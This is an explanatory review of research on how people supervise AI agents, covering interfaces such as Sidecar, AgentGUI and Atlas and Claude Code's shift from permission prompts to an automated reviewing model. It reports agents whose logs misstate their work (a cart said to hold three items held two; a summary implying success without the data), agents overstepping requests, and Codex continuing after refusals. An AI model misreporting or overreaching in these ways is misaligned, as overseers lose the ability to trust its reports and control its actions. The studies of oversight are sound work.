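*Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes Sidecar, a browser extension for people waiting a few minutes for an agent to finish. It adds a second chat beside the main one. A language model reads the main agent's conversation, trace and output so far, and lists decisions that the user's request didn't settle. For example, if the agent is building a website for organising a potluck and invents a formula for how many dishes guests should bring, Sidecar lists the formula as a decision to review, and the user can click on it to see the code. A separate list suggests things to explore, such as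 keeping track of allergies.

The user can discuss any of this in the second chat, which cannot change the main agent's work. She has to message the main agent herself if she wants it to act on an idea. Participants said this separation made them feel free to think through half-formed ideas.

Sixteen employees of a large technology company tried Sidecar, half making short videos and half building small web applications. Each did one task with Sidecar and one without. The median wait was a little over a minute either way.

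| | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting time spent on other browser tabs | 35% | 13% |
| Attention felt fragmented (median, 1 to 7) | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Felt involved in what the AI was doing (median, 1 to 7) | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| Mental demand (median, 1 to 7) | 2.5 | 5.0 |

While the agent was still working, six participants used the list to find decisions they didn't want. One realised that the agent was building a different game from the one they had in mind and stepped in. Without Sidecar, the same person had only understood what the agent was doing when the finished interface appeared. Others noticed how much they had left out of their instructions.

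The higher mental demand had good and bad causes. People were thinking more about their task, which they welcomed, but they also had to interpret suggestions and relate them to the agent's work. Suggestions too far ahead of the current work were tiring, and one participant described a loop in which each new idea prompted another before they had dealt with the last. A designer was happy to leave decisions about algorithms to the agent but wanted to know where it had got the font and spacing. Many participants also paid more attention to Sidecar than to the code.

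It isn't clear how much of the benefit came from the list of decisions, because the version without Sidecar also lacked the second chat. The study relied on behaviour, ratings and interviews and didn't score the finished videos and applications, so people may have been more involved without producing anything better.

#### Agentic Path Maps

Agentic Path Maps show what the result would have been if the agent had made other choices. The experiment used data analysis, where two competent analysts can get different results from the same data by treating outliers differently, adjusting for different variables or using different statistical models.

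The researchers chose two questions: whether having children affects the rate of extramarital affairs and whether size affects who wins fights between capuchin monkeys. For each, they took nine defensible analyses from a set that experts had prepared, with results ranging from negative to positive. An AI agent then carried out the analyses. On the map, each column is one analysis, each row is one option, and filled boxes show which options an analysis used. The results appear above the columns in order of size.

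Forty-eight people with some knowledge of statistics gave their best guess before and after seeing the agent's work. For one question they saw a single analysis, always the one with the highest or lowest result. For the other they saw either three analyses or all nine. The researchers measured deference with the "weight of advice":

weight of advice = (final guess − first guess) / (result shown − first guess)

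Someone who starts at 0, sees a result of 10 and moves to 6 has given the advice a weight of 0.6. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and 1 means adopting it completely.

People gave an extreme result about 0.28 less weight when they could see alternatives, and their final guesses were closer to the middle of the nine results. They also spent about 138 seconds longer reviewing the analyses. On a nine-point scale, they rated the mental load from the task itself 0.67 points higher and the load from its presentation 0.41 points higher. Their ratings of the effort that helps people learn rose by only 0.18 points, and this increase was uncertain.

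Showing nine analyses seemed to reduce deference a little more than showing three, but also to add more mental load, and the differences were too uncertain to settle which is better. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues consider a small sample a promising compromise. Their interviews give a stronger reason to show at least some alternatives. When asked what they would try next, only six of the 48 participants named a specific variable or model to change, and ten more said vaguely that they would change one. Advising people to question the agent's assumptions probably won't help much if they can't think of alternatives.

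The experiment favored the map because the single result was always the most misleading one available. A result from the middle of the range would have misled people less. The map also doesn't show which analysis is right, so moving towards the middle doesn't necessarily bring people closer to the truth. One participant picked the analysis that best matched what they already believed, and two worried that people would run many analyses and keep the one they liked. An agent that drew up its own list of alternatives might also include bad analyses or leave out the one that mattered.

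A small map would suit the aquarium task. The agent could show the family's saving with and without the residents' price, and the user would need only a few seconds to pick the one that applied to her.

### Runs that last for hours

Long runs make it harder to find anything in a trace, let alone evaluate it. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface that splits the record into several views. One separates the agent's reasoning from its tool calls and the tools' responses, another shows how long each activity took, and others show commands and technical details.

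Eight participants answered questions about two long traces, one with AgentGUI and one with an existing dashboard. They took an average of 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 with the dashboard. They answered 93 percent of questions correctly with AgentGUI and 80 percent with the dashboard, although one low score with the dashboard accounts for part of that difference. They also reported less mental demand, effort and frustration with AgentGUI.

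Participants answered questions about facts in the record, such as what files the agent had produced or how it had spent its time, with guidance on where to look. Finding these facts is a useful skill, but it is different from judging whether a result is right. A person could correctly report which aquarium pages the agent had opened and what youth price it had used without realising that the price was a guess.

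AgentGUI also has an automated manager, a language model that compares an agent's work with the task and sends the work back if something is missing. One round of this review raised one small model's completion rate from 44 to 78 percent. But the scoring program checked only whether the required files existed, so this result doesn't show that their contents were correct.

In *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) address the harder problem of understanding a scientific investigation that an agent carried out alone. Their interface displays the run as a tree with the research goal at the root. Branches show which directions the agent pursued, postponed or ruled out, with reasons. Users can move from a finding to the step that produced it, or rearrange papers, hypotheses and experiments as a table, timeline or graph.

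Fourteen researchers each reviewed two agent runs on their own questions, one in Atlas and one in an ordinary chat window with a file viewer. The runs lasted 84 minutes on average and produced about 170 items each. On a seven-point scale, participants rated their understanding of the agent's decisions at a median of 6.0 with Atlas and 3.8 with the chat. Their median workload score was 8.8 out of 20 with Atlas and 12.0 with the chat.

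The chat transcript contained the same abandoned directions as the tree, but people often couldn't find them there, much as Norman's crews overlooked the control wheel. Once the directions were visible, eight participants used them as a list of things to try next.

Three people preferred the chat to Atlas for keeping track of where they were, and two of them said this was because they were still learning Atlas. More importantly, the researchers measured how well people felt they understood the run, not whether they understood it correctly. Some participants found both interfaces equally useful for questions such as whether two findings contradicted each other, because they still had to read the findings and think.

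Some errors are also too small to appear as a branch. Before building Atlas, the researchers interviewed 12 people who use agents for research. One discovered by accident that an agent had limited an experiment to 20 samples instead of 2,000. Another confirmed that an agent had followed the plan, and only later found a programming error that changed the result.

### When the trace is wrong

A careful reader can still be misled if the log doesn't match what the agent did. In the pizza task, one participant also ordered garlic puffs and fries. According to the log, the agent had added three items to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser contained only two.

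A similar error came up when six researchers used Atlas in their own work for about a week. The chat summary of one run suggested that an experiment had succeeded, but the tree showed that the agent had never retrieved the dataset. Here the user could see the error in the more detailed record, whereas in the pizza task the user had to go beyond the log and check the website.

Screenshots provide some independent evidence, because the software captures them, whereas the agent writes its own descriptions. But Magentic-UI sometimes took a screenshot before the page had loaded, and sometimes the agent cited text further down the page than the screenshot reached. The researchers had to replace such images by hand for their second study, and a real user would have had to visit the website.

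An interface could reduce this problem by marking which parts of a trace the software recorded and which the agent wrote, and by putting the end result next to the agent's claim about it. For the pizza order, it could show the final contents of the cart beside the line that reports three items. The agent's stated reasons are harder to check, because the user has no independent record of why it guessed a price instead of asking her for one.

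## Claude Code: hidden file names and permission prompts

A user who sees an agent making a mistake can stop the agent early instead of repairing the mistake after the run. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, gives users several chances to do this. In 2026 Anthropic cut back two of them. It hid the names of the files the agent was reading, then restored some of them after developers complained. Later it stopped asking most users to approve each action, after finding that they approved nearly everything.

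### What the programmer sees

Claude Code began as a program for the terminal, a window that displays only text. Suppose a programmer at an online shop asks it why some customers get two payment receipts. Claude, Anthropic's language model, searches the project, reads files, edits code and runs commands such as tests. She can follow its work in four places:

| Display | When it appears | What she might see |
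|---|---|---|
| Progress line | While the agent reads or searches | The file name "suppliers/payments.py" |
| Plan | Before the agent starts making changes, if she has asked for a plan | "Stop the payment code from sending a second email" |
| Permission prompt | Before a command or an edit | The command, and a choice of whether to allow it |
| Code changes | With each edit and at the end | The lines removed and added |

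The agent has gone wrong here, because that file handles payments to the shop's suppliers and has nothing to do with customers. If she recognises the file's name, she can press Escape and send the agent to the right folder within seconds. Since May 2025, users have also been able to send the agent corrections while it works, according to Anthropic's changelog (2026).

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent reads and searches files without asking permission, because neither action changes anything. She would therefore not have seen a permission prompt, and the progress line is her earliest sign that the agent is looking in the wrong place.

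### "Read 3 files"

In early 2026, version 2.1.20 replaced the file names with summaries such as "Read 3 files". On 11 February, the complaints reached Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, in a thread titled *Claude Code Is Being Dumbed Down*. Boris Cherny, whom Fortune (2026) identifies as the head of Claude Code, replied the same day under the name bcherny.

Cherny explained that the old display no longer suited the agent's longer runs. When Anthropic first released the agent, Claude could work alone for less than 30 seconds before going wrong, but now it often ran for minutes, hours or even days. Listing every step of such a run could bury the important ones, and a terminal has little room and only one font size. Anthropic's staff had used the shorter display for more than a month before its release. Cherny said most users preferred it, though he gave no figures, and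 admitted that it had "missed the mark" for some.

The developers who objected wanted the file names so they could step in. One said seeing the files had often prompted them to interrupt and supply missing context. Another, a chief technology officer, saw Claude go down the wrong path at least once a day, because files containing a word like "payment" can belong to different parts of a business. This person wanted to spend the first three seconds checking what Claude was reading, then move on to another task.

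Several people asked what use a file count was to them. "Read 3 files" would look the same whether the agent had opened the customer code or the supplier code. Cherny replied that Anthropic didn't want to hide everything because it wanted users to have some understanding of what the model was doing. But a file count shows only that the agent is busy, not how its activity relates to the task.

Claude Code already had a "verbose mode" for people who wanted more detail, but it showed far more than file names. A developer who listens to the output line by line pointed out that, unlike sighted users, they could not skip the extra text. Cherny changed verbose mode to show the file names and moved the model's reasoning and its helper agents' output to a separate view.

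This was close to what people had asked for, but many didn't realise it. They kept replying that they did not want verbose mode, because they remembered what it used to do. One had scripts that relied on the old output. Cherny agreed that Anthropic should probably have renamed the mode. HOLD on flight 214 was a far more serious case of people misjudging what a label meant.

On 17 February Anthropic also changed the default display. According to its changelog, the current file or search pattern now appeared beneath the summary line while the agent was reading or searching. This gives the chief technology officer the first three seconds, but it helps less if someone looks away, because the name appears only during the reading or searching.

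Neither side had measured whether file names help people catch mistakes. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) later provided some evidence of how many people use them, from interviews with 18 software practitioners followed by a survey of 115. In the survey, 26 percent said they watch which files an agent reads, and 46 percent wanted to see more clearly what it had accessed. So Cherny was probably right that most users didn't rely on the file names, but those who did were not a tiny group.

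Some developers in the thread also missed seeing the model's reasoning. One had often seen Claude write that it needed to look at several things and then not look at them, which was a useful time to interrupt. Futurism describes a later complaint that new versions no longer displayed this text. Reasoning can reveal a wrong assumption that a file name would not, but the file name is more reliable because the software can record it.

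### What experienced users do

A week after the thread, Anthropic published *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people supervise the agent. It draws on millions of interactions with Claude Code and with other companies' software built on Claude. People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40 percent.

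Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with about ten sessions. In the study, a turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users oversee the agent as they gain experience. New users check each action beforehand and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but there are other possible explanations. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. Claude Code also required manual approval by default at the time, so some of the change may be people finding a setting they had already wanted. And people who stay for 750 sessions may have differed from other users from the start.

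The reasons for interrupting say more about what a display should show. Claude sorted 500,000 interruptions by their apparent cause:

| Reason for interrupting | Share | What the person needed to know |
|---|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% | What the agent was reading and assuming |
| Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% | Whether it was making progress, and on what |
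| They had enough help to continue alone | 7% | What it had already done |
| They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% | Which step it had reached |
| To change the requirements | 5% | Perhaps nothing about the agent |

(The last column is inferred from the reasons and is not part of the study.) A line such as "Read 3 files" has some use, since a rising count suggests that the agent is not stuck. But it helps very little with the most common reason, correcting what the agent knows.

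A later survey, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), is consistent with this. It asked 203 developers why they intervene. The most common answers were that the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction (65 percent), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54 percent), or changed more than they had asked for (51 percent). Only 34 percent said they intervened because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. The answers are self-reported, but they suggest that people watch an agent mainly to keep it on task.

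The agent can take over some of this work by asking questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches. But Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not stop at the right moments. An agent can ask only about choices it notices, and in the receipt example the agent assumed it was in the right folder.

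Anthropic concluded that product developers should give people "trustworthy visibility" into what agents are doing, along with simple ways to redirect them. It advised against rules requiring people to approve every action, because such rules could slow the work without making it safer.

### Why people approve almost everything

By August 2026, Anthropic had more evidence for that advice. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of permission prompts but rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude presented.

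The first figure does not by itself show that people were careless. Most prompts concern safe, routine commands, and if 97 percent of them were harmless, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97 percent. A person who rejects a plan may have caught a mistake or may just prefer another approach. Still, a plan gives people much more to judge than a permission prompt does. The programmer might see from the plan that the agent is about to change how the shop pays its suppliers. A prompt to run the project's tests would look reasonable even if the agent were working on the wrong code, because running the tests is harmless.

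Many prompts also give people too little information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. Products give more information about file edits, by previewing the changed lines, and about whole plans, by presenting them in readable form, but they don't do this for individual commands.

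*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a prompt might show a script's name but not which files the script would change.

Repetition makes matters worse, because few people can keep reading every prompt carefully for long. In a conversation published by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic's Cat Wu recalled that when Claude Code first came out she would read every prompt "extremely carefully" and often say no. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 48 percent said they read permission requests carefully, 34 percent said they skim them, and 21 percent said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every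 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of working faster.

In the same survey, 77 percent said they look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64 percent said the same of unexpected requests. But a person has to read at least some of a request to notice that it is risky or unexpected.

Developers who review code carefully don't seem to be much more careful when approving actions. Wu and colleagues found that 61 percent of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of other developers, a difference that was not significant. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't. This association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted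 for how often and how long people had used agents. The adjustment matters because heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more actions.

Developers who inspected the changed lines of code were more cautious about approving four of the riskier types of action. Wu and colleagues suggest that the changes give people something concrete to check, but careful people may also just be more likely to inspect them.

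Anthropic reports that users started a quarter of interactive sessions with permission checks turned off altogether. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn against software that learns what to allow from a person's past approvals, because the person may have given those approvals out of fatigue.

### The planted commands

Anthropic's alternative is "auto mode", in which another AI model reviews actions in place of the user. Reads, searches and edits inside the project skip this review, but most other actions go through it. When the reviewing model blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

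To compare the check with human approval, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to use Claude Code in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the command did no harm. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring.

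They caught 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Anthropic also reports how often one caught a command that the other missed, which is enough to fill in the rest:

| | Tester rejected it | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Automated check allowed it | 6 | 110 |

If the testers had reviewed every command alongside the check, they would have added only six catches, raising the total from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. The testers weren't catching a kind of danger that the check missed.

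Testers caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more prompts. This fits approval fatigue, although testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been faster clickers to begin with. Fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands even early on.

These figures may not apply directly to working programmers. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the company benefits if users let the agent run for longer. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had no files or customers to lose. A programmer whose own database was at risk might have looked more carefully. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful than usual. The gap between 13.6 and 89 percent is so large that the check would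 probably still do better in a more realistic study, though perhaps by much less.

The study also compared the check only with the ordinary permission prompt, not with a prompt that explained what the command would do or one that appeared only for unusual actions. Wu and colleagues propose previews of an action's effects, but they leave open whether previews would improve people's decisions or only make them more confident. The Magentic-UI results are a reason to test previews before relying on them.

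Anthropic's evidence from real use is less conclusive. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent in auto mode. But users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work. An AI model graded the harm, and the sample included only accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data.

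In Anthropic's earlier tests, the check missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. It wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic wrote that the change was arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action. It still recommends that people themselves review high-stakes changes to live systems.

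Auto mode became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's main individual and team plans on 14 August. In October, Anthropic announced that it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested whether rules that people write in advance protect them from an agent that sometimes goes beyond their request. According to Salerno and colleagues' summary of the results, 113 participants supervised a simulated day of the agent's work, and the written rules blocked less overreach than either human approval of each action or automated review. For most of the rules, people chose "ask me", which sent the decisions back to them during the work, and they then approved most of the overreach themselves.

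### Seeing an action without having to approve it

Whether people should approve each action is a separate question from whether they should be able to see it. A progress line can show the file name without requiring a response, and a permission prompt can require a decision while showing almost nothing useful. The planted commands are strong evidence against relying on approval of every action, but they are not evidence that people can do without information about those actions.

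Removing permission prompts makes the other displays more important, because users also relied on the prompts to know that something was about to happen. If experienced users supervise by interrupting, as Anthropic believes, they need to see enough to know when to interrupt.

Visibility also has drawbacks. In the October study, 42 percent of respondents said they sometimes skim or skip an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. Yet 58 percent wanted a lasting record of what the agent had done. These answers are compatible, because people can keep a full log without reading all of it. The file name is short and relevant enough at a glance to show by default, while the file's contents can stay hidden until the user presses a key.

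Seeing an action afterwards is enough only if the person can still undo it. The programmer can restore the supplier code from an earlier version, but she can't recall a receipt that has gone out to a customer. It makes sense to require approval only for actions that can't be undone, which might not cause many interruptions. In the February study, Claude judged only 0.8 percent of the actions taken through Anthropic's interface for other software to be irreversible. Rare prompts might also get more attention than frequent ones, although none of these studies tested that.

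People need to see what they are being asked to approve. On 30 October 2026, Anthropic changed the list where Claude Code users can approve recently blocked actions. According to the changelog, users can no longer approve an action there if they can't read it in full, including when it doesn't fit in the terminal window. They may still not understand the text they are shown.

People also need to see what an agent does after they refuse a request. One practitioner Salerno and colleagues interviewed refused several requests from a different coding agent, Codex. Codex stopped asking but kept working, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether its new approach still respected the refusals. Users often want the agent to find another way, and Claude also looks for one when the automated check blocks it. But "no" could mean "don't use this command" or "don't do this at all", and a single button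 doesn't distinguish between them. Salerno and colleagues recommend separate ways to refuse one action and to rule out a whole approach.
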